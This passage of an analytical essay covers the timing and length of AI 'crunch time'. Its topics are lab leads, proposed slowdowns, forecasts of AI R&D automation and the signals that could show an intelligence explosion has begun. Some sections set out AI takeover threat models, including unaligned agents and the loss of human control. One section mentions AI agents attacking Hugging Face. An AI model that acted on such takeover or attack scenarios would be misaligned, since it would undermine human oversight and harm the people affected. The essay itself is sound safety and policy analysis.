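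The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the tax will fall again, which depends on AI becoming good at questions whose answers nobody can quickly check. Cotra expects AI to do best where there is fast feedback, which is one reason it is so good at coding. If good judgement doesn't develop by default, the tax could stay high well into strong superintelligence, and researchers would not get an easier period later.

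If the safety tax peaks in the middle, it would also be risky for a laboratory to save all its time for the peak, because by then it may have a system it can no longer control. If it stops when AI R&D automation arrives, before the tax is highest, it will need to slow down again later. Early AGI still needs its own safety work, because it is the first stage with appreciable risk and nobody can deal with that risk afterwards. Meanwhile, people can prepare the political agreements that would let companies accept a tax too high for any one of them to bear alone.

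### Spending a lead

One source of delay is the laboratory lead, the time by which the leading developer is ahead of its nearest rival. *Slowing AI* points out that if a laboratory uses up its lead by slowing down now, it can't use that lead later.

Suppose the leading laboratory will finish a dangerous model in month 24 and its only rival is six months behind. Safety work continues throughout, and a month of it is worth three times as much (an invented figure) once researchers can work on the dangerous model itself. If the leader stops developing AI for the first six months, both laboratories finish the dangerous model in month 30. If the leader carries on until month 24 and then holds its model back for six months, the rival still finishes in month 30. The delay is the same either way, but in the second case researchers spend six months working with the model they most need to understand.

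The late plan only works if the leader still has a lead in month 24. The table shows how many points each plan earns if the lead lasts until the leader finishes its model, and how many it earns if the rival catches up just before then.

| How the leader spends its six months | Lead survives | Lead disappears | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All early | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Three early, three late | 36 | 27 | 31.5 |
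| All late | 42 | 24 | 33 |

If a late month is worth three early months, it is better to save the lead when it has more than a one-in-three chance of surviving. If a late month is worth only one and a half early months, the lead needs more than a two-in-three chance. In general, the chance must exceed one divided by the value of a late month, measured in early months.

A lead can disappear if the rival steals the model. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo said it was quite plausible that China would steal a frontier model from a US company. The leader might also fail to recognise that its model is dangerous, and so never stop. When the rival catches up in month 30, it has to use what the leader has learned, or the six months will only have postponed the problem.

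Six months may also be optimistic. Cotra bets that the leading few companies will be within a month of each other at the start of crunch time. The capability gap could widen after that, because if two companies follow the same accelerating curve a month apart, the difference in what their systems can do keeps growing. But the leader would still be only a month ahead, so it could delay by no more than a month before losing its lead.

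Even when the late plan works, it relies on one company stopping at the last minute and solving alignment before its rivals catch up. Things go well this way in one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write. According to the summary of his interview with Rodriguez, he considers it a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for.

*Slowing AI* argues that slowing by policy now, by contrast, mostly doesn't use up the ability to slow later, because policies that slow dangerous AI make similar policies more likely in the future. For example, a government that has learned to monitor computing power can tighten a limit on it without starting again. This seems right for rules that work. It is less obvious for an emergency measure that achieves nothing, since its failure may make another one harder to pass.

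A policy can still shrink a lead, depending on whom it slows. *Slowing AI* gives the example of a temporary ban on training runs that use more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). The leaders would wait while everyone below the limit caught up. Raising the price of computing power would slow all laboratories by roughly the same amount, and making it harder for ideas to spread would mainly slow those behind. A rule that halves everyone's speed turns a six-month lead into a twelve-month lead, because the rival needs twice as long to make the same progress. A rule that binds only American companies preserves their leads over each other but shrinks their lead over China.

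### How much time people could buy

The amount of time available depends mostly on how many parties have to agree. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause but wants companies to slow down for what he calls the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". His proposals for legislation include a speed limit that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone used a new model significantly more capable than earlier ones to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, by at least six weeks.

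In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) uses a model of AI progress built at the AI Futures Project to estimate what these measures would achieve. His figures are medians with wide uncertainty. For the 60-to-90-day wait, he generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

| Who has to act | What they do | How much time it buys |
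|---|---|---|
| One company | Delays pretraining by six weeks while other research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive, probably a slight underestimate (Lifland) |
| One company | Waits 14 days before using each new model for AI R&D | About 2 weeks before full automation of AI R&D and 4 weeks before AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
| A national government | Requires a wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months before the same two milestones (Lifland) |
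| The US and China | Agree to slow down together | Possibly many years |

Postponing one training run moves the dangerous period back by a few days, whereas a waiting period seems to both delay and lengthen it. Under the 60-to-90-day rule, full automation of AI R&D comes about two months later, but the automation of nearly all white-collar work comes 3.5 to 5 months later. The gap between the two milestones therefore appears to grow by 1.5 to 3 months, though subtracting medians is a crude way to estimate this. A longer gap makes sense because the wait applies to every new model, so it adds the most delay when new models arrive fastest. The rule thus lengthens something close to crunch time in Cotra's sense, which might be more useful than moving the whole period back by the same amount.

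All of this is still well short of what Amodei asked for. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time to advance alignment. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would add less than half a year, unless the agency extended it substantially. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is nearly speechless at how inadequate he finds Anthropic's 14 days. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might be enough to go from the start of self-improvement to the critical level, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Lifland's estimates are shorter still, presumably because a company can keep using its older models while it waits.

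OpenAI also slowed down in 2026. The Indian Express reports that the company paused training on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, for a little more than two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users. Because OpenAI acted alone, the pause gave the world about two extra weeks at most.

Companies that delay alone also lose some of their lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimated that the delay gave everyone else a few days. That isn't quite a fair measure, since Anthropic wanted the six weeks to improve the new model's security and alignment. But it shows how little one company can affect the overall pace, even when it gives up something it considers valuable.

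A national slowdown has a similar limit. Freedom Bunker also reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right and China doesn't slow down, the United States could slow down for a year at most before losing its lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially because China might not push the frontier much further after catching up.

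Lifland thinks a year or two of slowdown isn't enough to make the risk very small. He thinks that would take many years, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, so it probably requires a deal with China. He would pause AI R&D as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it, and look for ways to slow China down. Kokotajlo also wants a verified deal between the United States and China. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions, because progress would be too fast and the AI systems' work too complex for humans to understand. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists buying time as the first of its principles.

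### Ten years in small steps

Cotra would also prefer the transition to take ten or twenty years rather than one. How much slowing down that would require depends on how fast AI would otherwise go. She says the people who want to speed AI up often expect AI to take 50 or 100 years to spread through the economy, and would like it to take 35.

She thinks it is better to inch upwards than to pause for ten years, unpause and then have a jump. She calls this a bit of a quibble and doesn't argue for it at length, but it fits her view that pausing is a matter of degree. Developers could choose how much AI labour goes into making more and better AI, from almost all of it, which is the default, to none, which is a full pause, and they could change the share as they went along. Pausing at too low a level would give up some of the help that makes the extra time useful, because slightly more advanced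 systems might be much better at, say, defending against engineered diseases and still not be hard to control. She imagines a series of little pauses and redirections, which would keep the world for longer at the stage where AI is very useful but hasn't yet escaped control.

A long pause followed by a jump could also waste what people had learned. If chip factories kept running and researchers kept having ideas, the first models after the pause might be far more capable than the last ones before it. Safety researchers would then have spent the ten-year pause studying systems that nobody would build any more. If capabilities advanced in small steps, they could test their methods on each new model before the next one arrived.

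A reader of *Slowing AI* suggested that it would be worth researching in advance how to hold crunch time in a stable state for a very long time. Cotra's small steps are one such proposal, and a required waiting period is a modest version of it. Both assume that people can tell after each step whether the next one is safe. Häggström doubts this. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver has no idea where the edge is. Slowing to 50 would give the driver a bit longer before going over, but Häggström thinks the only sensible choice is to stop the car. Cotra would agree to stop at the brink of an intelligence explosion and hopes that people will, but they would have to know that they had reached it.

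## Forecasting when the window opens and closes

Preparing for crunch time requires knowing roughly when the window will open and close. Forecasters have worked much harder on the opening because they can tie it to future AI capabilities. The closing date is harder to define, but missing it is worse because work finished afterwards is nearly worthless.

### When influence runs out

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues for planning around the point of no return, when people lose the ability to prevent an AI takeover. People use AI forecasts to plan careers, reasoning that if AI will take over soon, they should avoid plans that take a long time to produce results. Kokotajlo thinks this is nearly right, but that they have the wrong date in mind. They picture AI firmly in political control of the world, ordering humans about, but people may have lost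 the ability to prevent this years earlier. The point of no return could also come years before milestones that forecasters like to use, such as the world economy doubling in four years.

He sketches three ways this could happen. In the first, a superhuman AI agent is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it and other groups will soon build their own. There isn't time to persuade them of the danger, and only another unaligned AI could oppose theirs. The AI systems might need years to conquer the world, but the outcome is already settled. In the second, weak and narrow AI systems, none of them dangerous alone, spread through the economy. Capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and AI makes so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow it down or keep it out of positions of power. In the third, AI isn't good at much except persuasion, but persuasion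 tools have made politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take AI risk seriously. The community working on AI risk might also have broken up or become worse at finding the truth.

The persuasion case is a problem for anyone who dates the start of crunch time by AI R&D automation, because the window might close before it opens. The point of no return could arrive while people are still doing nearly all AI research.

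One reader objected that there is no such date, and compared the problem to stopping a falling ball. When it becomes too late to stop the ball depends on what people have to stop it with. A net that can catch anything slower than 20 metres a second works for about two seconds after the ball is dropped, and one that can catch a ball at twice that speed works for about four. Influence over AI has a much less clear cutoff, and people lose it gradually. The reader said some was lost when OpenAI launched, some in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

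Kokotajlo agreed with most of this. He pointed out that his post defined the point relative to a "we", a group that has some influence now but could later have drastically less. The post also allowed for a gradual loss, but the reader complained that this looked like an afterthought, given that the title implied a date.

The objection seems correct, but people can still use a closing date if they specify how much influence must be lost by then. If influence falls by 20% a year, it drops to half of today's level in about three years and to a tenth in about ten. In his post, Kokotajlo describes having "significantly less influence", but in his replies he describes influence that has mostly dried up. If those mean a half and a tenth, the closing dates are about seven years apart.

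The window also closes at different times for different projects. Campaigners for a law that takes two years to pass have to start at least two years before legislators lose their influence, while an engineer who can change how a laboratory trains its next model might still be useful in the last few weeks. Kokotajlo later added that anyone deciding whether to attend graduate school should consider points of no return unrelated to AI, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic.

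Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), also expects the loss to be gradual but still finds the term useful. For him, the point of no return comes when, for practical purposes, human decisions can no longer change how things play out. He lists it separately from the dates when AI takes over AI R&D, when AI is visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead.

### Milestones for the opening

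Forecasts of when the window opens are hard to compare because forecasters predict different milestones. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has mostly forecast the "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that a company trying to build AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

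Their main evidence was METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They had estimated that it doubled every five and a half months. Kokotajlo cut his estimate to four months and Lifland cut his to four and a half. Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people one year, rather than three years.

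Nobody is sure what time horizon an automated coder needs, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other forecasting methods in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

Kokotajlo's median estimates for the uplift method were that AI was making engineers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the extra speed (uplift minus one) was doubling every five months, and that the automated coder would arrive at an uplift of 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date of May 2028.

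The forecast date is sensitive to the inputs. If the doubling time is three and a half months, the date shifts earlier, to November 2027. If AI was making engineers only 4% faster in August 2026, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, it becomes spring 2030.

All three methods gave similar dates, which AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs to all three, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model was too confident. He lowered its probability of an automated coder, an early milestone, from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

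OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That date is a target rather than a forecast. OpenAI has reasons to sound ambitious about its own products, but it also decides how much money and computing power to spend on reaching the target.

Cotra's milestone is broader. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she expected AI to be better than any human expert at every task a person can do remotely from a computer, probably by some point in the early 2030s. She later said she had underestimated progress. AI could automate AI R&D well before it beats the best virologists at virology, so her forecast implies that the window will open before AI reaches her milestone.

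A Forecasting Research Institute survey in the spring of 2026 produced much later dates. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, in 2047. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI R&D automation could come years before AI meets this demanding definition, but even a ten-year gap would put the window's opening around 2040.

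The table combines these dates with Cotra's estimate that the window will last six to eighteen months. Its third row uses a newer forecast, from November 2026, for a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | What it implies for the window |
|---|---|---|---|
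| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Opens some time after mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Opens some time after mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Opens in 2027 and closes between mid-2027 and mid-2029 |
| OpenAI's target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Opens by March 2028 and closes by September 2029 |
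| Cotra, February 2026 | Better than any expert at all remote work | Early 2030s | Opens before the early 2030s and may have closed by then |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Better than most professionals at all non-physical work | 2047 to 2050 | Probably opens in the late 2030s or the 2040s |

An automated coder isn't enough to open the window if people still have to decide which experiments to run. Cotra's milestone, AI that beats every expert at remote work, might mark the end of the window rather than the beginning, because such AI may be close to uncontrollable superintelligence. So two people who both forecast "2030" could disagree about whether there will be anything left to do in 2031.

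### The revisions of November 2026

The newest forecasts followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

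In three months, Lifland moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to about 2027. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress of the group, gave less than a 4% chance in August that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

They reached the new dates in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of recent improvement in research taste (the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying) gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating how much Anthropic's staff say AI helps them gives mid-2028. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate for November, gives February 2027, or a later date if the runs must also match a slower pace in May.

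These results agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most depend on what one company's staff and systems were doing in 2026. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues say that the staff's reports may be too bullish. They also say that their modelling may contain errors because they published quickly on an urgent topic, but they think errors are very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

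Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts like these rely too much on tidy benchmark tasks. He uses data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. This is a good reason to distrust benchmark extrapolations, but it is weaker evidence against the November forecasts, which drew heavily on work inside Anthropic. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company hadn't released data of the same quality. It would help a lot if all three companies published the same measurements.

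Mowshowitz is somewhere in between, putting the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks people were right to shorten their timelines, and should have made many of those updates months earlier. But he worries that some are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

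Some of the November forecasts are about when the window closes. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland's fear that people could lose control of the future in as little as three months, or within a year, and reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could potentially take over within six to twelve months. Lifland was describing a worry, not giving a median, but if it came true, humans would lose control between February and November 2027, possibly before a superhuman AI researcher existed. Anyone waiting for that milestone before switching to direct work might be too late.

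All of these dates could also be wrong if people slow AI down. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if developers went as fast as technically feasible. A pause could therefore delay the window by years without proving the forecasters mistaken.

### How long it will stay open

Cotra's six to eighteen months is a wide range for a planner. A researcher could run several rounds of experiments in eighteen months but might barely finish one in six. A simple model by Tom Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues include among their methods, gives roughly a year until superintelligence, assuming better software alone can sustain the intelligence explosion.

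In August the AI Futures Project began accounting for the time it takes to train a new model after someone finds an improvement, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. Halstead also worried about delays that idealised models leave out, so in a quarter of his simulations he required at least six months between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. These adjustments are partly guesswork, but they help explain why careful people hesitate to forecast a window of a few weeks.

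The window's length probably also depends on when it opens. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that if each improvement in AI is harder to find, AI R&D will be automated later and progress afterward will be slower. An early intelligence explosion would also come mostly from software improvements, which AI can make faster than it can design chips or build chip factories. A window that opens in 2027 is therefore more likely to be near the short end of Cotra's range than one that opens in 2040.

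### Three possible opening dates

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the window has a 25% chance of opening at the start of 2028, a 35% chance at the start of 2030 and a 40% chance at the start of 2035. A training programme that will be ready at the end of 2029 has a 75% chance of being in time, because it will be ready if the window opens in 2030 or 2035. A programme that will be ready at the end of 2031 has only a 40% chance, because it will be in time only if the window opens in 2035.

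The average opening date is mid-2031. A planner who aimed for that date would be too late 60% of the time, and a programme that is ready only a year after the window closes is still no use.

The later programme could still be the better choice, but the extra two years would have to make it almost twice as good, since 75 divided by 40 is about 1.9. The 25% chance of a 2028 window doesn't affect this comparison, because neither programme would be ready by then. That chance does matter a lot to somebody choosing between a training programme and something they could finish next year.

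A delay does more harm when the window is short. Suppose the first programme slips by six months, to the middle of 2030. If windows last six months, the programme misses the 2030 window completely, and its chance of being in time falls from 75% to 40%. If windows last eighteen months, it is ready for the last twelve months of the 2030 window. Counting that as two-thirds of a success gives it a score of 63%.

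### Which dates to plan for

The example treats being in time as equally valuable in every scenario. Forethought argues that people should multiply each scenario's probability by their leverage in it, meaning the expected impact of their effort if that scenario happens. Its January 2026 note compares leverage, but not probability, across three scenarios in which full AI R&D automation arrives by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

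If transformative AI arrives in 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build it, in a world much like the present one. There will be no binding international agreements, and people will have little time to use AI labour. If it arrives in 2035, the United States will probably still lead, but other companies or a government project may have overtaken the current leaders, and institutions will have had about a decade to get used to AI. If it arrives in 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead.

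People often argue that the earliest scenario deserves the most attention because it is more neglected and carries a higher risk of AI takeover. Forethought accepts both points but thinks the argument leaves a lot out. Longer timelines let people understand the problem better and gather more resources. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and many of the people for AI safety, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large after eight more years. But governments and other funders would also have more time to act, so the world would be more likely to cope without the extra help.

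The note's most original point is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows would be good. Two of its contributors, Mia and Will, each multiplied four probabilities to estimate how likely a near-best future would be in each scenario, assuming no AI takeover. The table lists Mia's estimates first and Will's second.

| Condition for a near-best future | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
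|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They don't fail at reflecting on their values or at bargaining with others | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
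| Result, as published | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

Mia and Will disagree enormously about how good the future will be, but only the ratios between scenarios matter here. By their estimates, the future is worth about 30% to 50% more on medium timelines than on short ones, and 55% to 90% more on medium timelines than on long ones. Short timelines are worth less mainly because a few people might seize power, and long ones because authoritarian governments such as China's would probably have more influence. The 90% figure looks too high, because Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157 rather than 0.14. Correcting this lowers Mia's estimate of how much more the future is worth on medium timelines than on long ones from 93% to about 75%.

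Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario therefore has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce risk there by more than 1.3 points, on Mia's figures, or 1.5, on Will's. Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start direct work immediately meet this condition, and advises them to focus on short timelines.

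The note advises funders to focus on scenarios closer to 2035. On short timelines, funders would lack skilled people rather than money, and tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well without time to train researchers or build organisations. A slower takeoff would also give funders longer to pay for AI labour. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, the note tentatively recommends focusing on even longer timelines. Their work matters only if there is no AI takeover, which the note considers more likely if AI comes later.

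Forethought calls this a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. It says a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the future look best on short timelines. It considers the numbers less important than the general point that people should count the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk.

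Probability can easily outweigh these differences. If, after the November forecasts, somebody considers the 2027 scenario twice as likely as the 2035 one, the break-even falls from 1.3–1.5 percentage points to 0.65–0.77. They should then focus on 2027 even if they could reduce the risk somewhat less there than in 2035. Somebody who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's medians would need a far larger advantage in 2027 to justify planning for it.

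*Timelines to what?*, a post from the newsletter Multiplier, suggests forecasting the important decisions instead of what AI can do. It treats these decisions as a distribution over time and weights each period by how much leverage people have in it. The starting figures come from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who endorsed something like 15% of decision importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later.

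This is noticeably later than his forecasts of AI capability, which imply about a 50% chance of full AI R&D automation by March 2031. One reason is that if humans avoid the early dangers, they will still have to decide how to use AI to improve and expand civilisation. Someone who cares only about preventing AI takeover should probably put less weight on the later years.

The post then multiplies the pre-2029 share by three and divides the post-2036 share by three. It argues that work aimed at short timelines is more neglected, and is easier to target because people know which companies, techniques and politicians are likely to matter. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

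The post applies these figures to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy that would make them 40% more effective each year from 2029 to 2036. On Greenblatt's unadjusted figures, they give up the 15% of decision importance before 2029 and gain 40% of the next 45%, or 18%, so the degree is worth it. After the adjustment for leverage, they give up 44% and gain only 17%.

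The threefold multiplier is the least reliable part. The author took it from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and says it is quite possibly wrong. But work before 2029 only has to be 1.2 times as valuable as work in the following eight years for the student to do better by skipping the degree. Dividing the multiplier by 1.5, to allow for Will's view that the future is worth more on medium timelines, still leaves it at 2.

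That is a case against this degree at this time. The post's author doesn't think everyone should abandon longer-term plans, and isn't sure that the AI safety field as a whole has the balance wrong. Mowshowitz similarly argues that an individual plan isn't a good one if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it falls apart when nothing decisive happens in 2027. A master's degree at least stays useful if the window opens late. Research aimed at a late window is riskier, because it depends on guessing what AI development will look like by then.

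## How anyone would know that it had started

Forecasts give a range of years for when crunch time will start, and most plans for it involve acting differently once it does. So somebody has to notice that it has started, and other people have to believe them while there is still time to act.

A reader of Tyre's post on final crunch time asked who would declare crunch time and in what circumstances, whether there would be different levels of alert, and whether a declaration might attract unwanted attention. The reader worried that if nobody settled these questions in advance, people would spend far too much of the available time arguing about whether to start. Another reader imagined a network of people who have better things to do than AI safety for now, but who would switch to it once somebody gave the signal. At the moment there is nobody whose signal they would all accept.

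### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there will be no fire alarm for AI, meaning no signal so clear and public that people can act on it together without looking foolish. He started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, a student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. People didn't want to look panicky, so they all tried to seem calm while they checked how the others were reacting.

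A fire alarm solves this problem without providing better evidence. Most alarms are false, so a ringing bell is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard the bell, so nobody is embarrassed to walk out. Yudkowsky expects many signs that AGI is coming but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign short of an actual AGI. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, the main lesson was that chess was easier for machines than people had thought.

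Expertise doesn't help much in judging how close a technology is. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky accepts that these cases are hand-picked and that plenty of people who said "fifty years" must have been right. He argues that being right and being badly wrong feel the same until very late, especially for people outside the leading project, who don't know what its members know.

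He offers a test for anyone who says they are waiting for more evidence. Suppose you think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years. Imagine that everyone else on Earth thinks so too and agrees about what to do. If acting would then feel much easier, your hesitation wasn't really about AI timelines.

The events of September 2026 fit this argument only partly. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the heads of several leading laboratories called for slower progress, so it had clearly become respectable to worry before anyone had an undisputed AGI. But the Indian Express lists President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, among those who disagreed. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax". Yudkowsky had allowed that the signs might become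 blatant enough near the end for people to speak up, but he expected others to protest even then.

His argument is about everybody, though, and a smaller group may not need everyone to agree. A laboratory or research institute can decide privately what it will treat as the start, and individuals can do something similar. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered, and so said in public what would surprise them.

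Cotra likes a more systematic version of this, a Forecasting Research Institute panel of 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and superforecasters who answer detailed questions about the near future. One question is whether companies will say they are slowing hiring because of AI. She thinks the most flexible tool may be to have people make predictions, explain how those predictions connect to their longer-run views, and check later who was right. This won't make anyone act, but it makes it harder to explain away each sign after it appears.

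### Evidence from weakest to strongest

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that benchmark scores, which show how well an AI system does on a fixed set of tasks, are the easiest evidence to collect and the least informative. The scores consistently overstate how useful a system is because benchmark tasks are cleaner than real work. Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that models get close to full marks and the scores are no longer very informative. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that tests meant to be hard for years were saturating within months.

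Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks an AI system to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. But reproducing research is only a prerequisite for doing original research. Cotra says that even a perfect score on every current benchmark wouldn't convince her that an AI system could take over the world. She expects people to keep replacing saturated benchmarks with harder ones, which will saturate too, without anyone sounding the alarm.

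The next kind of evidence is how much work companies hand over to AI. Executives often announce the share of code that AI writes, but a high share can overstate the gain in productivity. One guess, in a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very low value.

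Cotra would rather know what share of a company's code changes were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. This would show both how capable the AI systems are and how far the company defers to them. If people have to approve everything, research can only go as fast as they can read, so a very fast intelligence explosion requires AI to do most of the reviewing and managing as well. But a careless company could score high on this measure with mediocre AI.

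Figures from Anthropic show that people still limit the pace of its AI agents' work. In March 2026, the agents worked more hours than the company's human staff for the first time, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, but they spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Work spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. A sudden drop in the agents' waiting time could mean that people had stopped checking their work.

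Controlled trials are stronger evidence because they measure speed directly. METR ran one comparing how quickly software developers got through their to-do lists with and without AI, and found that AI slowed them down. Cotra doesn't expect that result to last, but she values trials as a check on benchmarks. She would like companies to run their own by giving a new internal tool to some teams earlier than others and comparing how much the teams get done.

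There are few such trials, partly because they are hard to design. In late 2023 Cotra asked for funding proposals for benchmarks for AI agents and, separately, for all other kinds of evidence, which attracted much less interest. Trials are also slow. A four-month trial would use up a third of a twelve-month window, and its result would probably apply to a tool the company had already replaced.

Surveys of staff are quicker but less reliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of a risk report by Anthropic, cites METR's earlier findings that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. The review also says Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility that AI R&D could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. Anyone watching only for full automation would miss that speed-up.

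The strongest evidence is observed productivity, meaning that a company is making discoveries faster than it used to. Cotra calls this a very late but very clear signal, and says companies should definitely sound the alarm at that point. It is late because people can only measure a rate of progress after some progress has happened. If a company needs six months of results to be sure, and the window lasts twelve months, half the window is gone before anyone outside the company hears about it.

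In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking several measures, including the share of AI R&D spending that goes to capital rather than labor. They also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether human oversight can keep pace. No single measure is good enough alone. For example, a rising capital share could be a sign that AI is replacing researchers, or it could just mean that companies are buying more chips to train larger models.

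*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It still recommends collecting better indicators, because the public depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### Who should see the evidence

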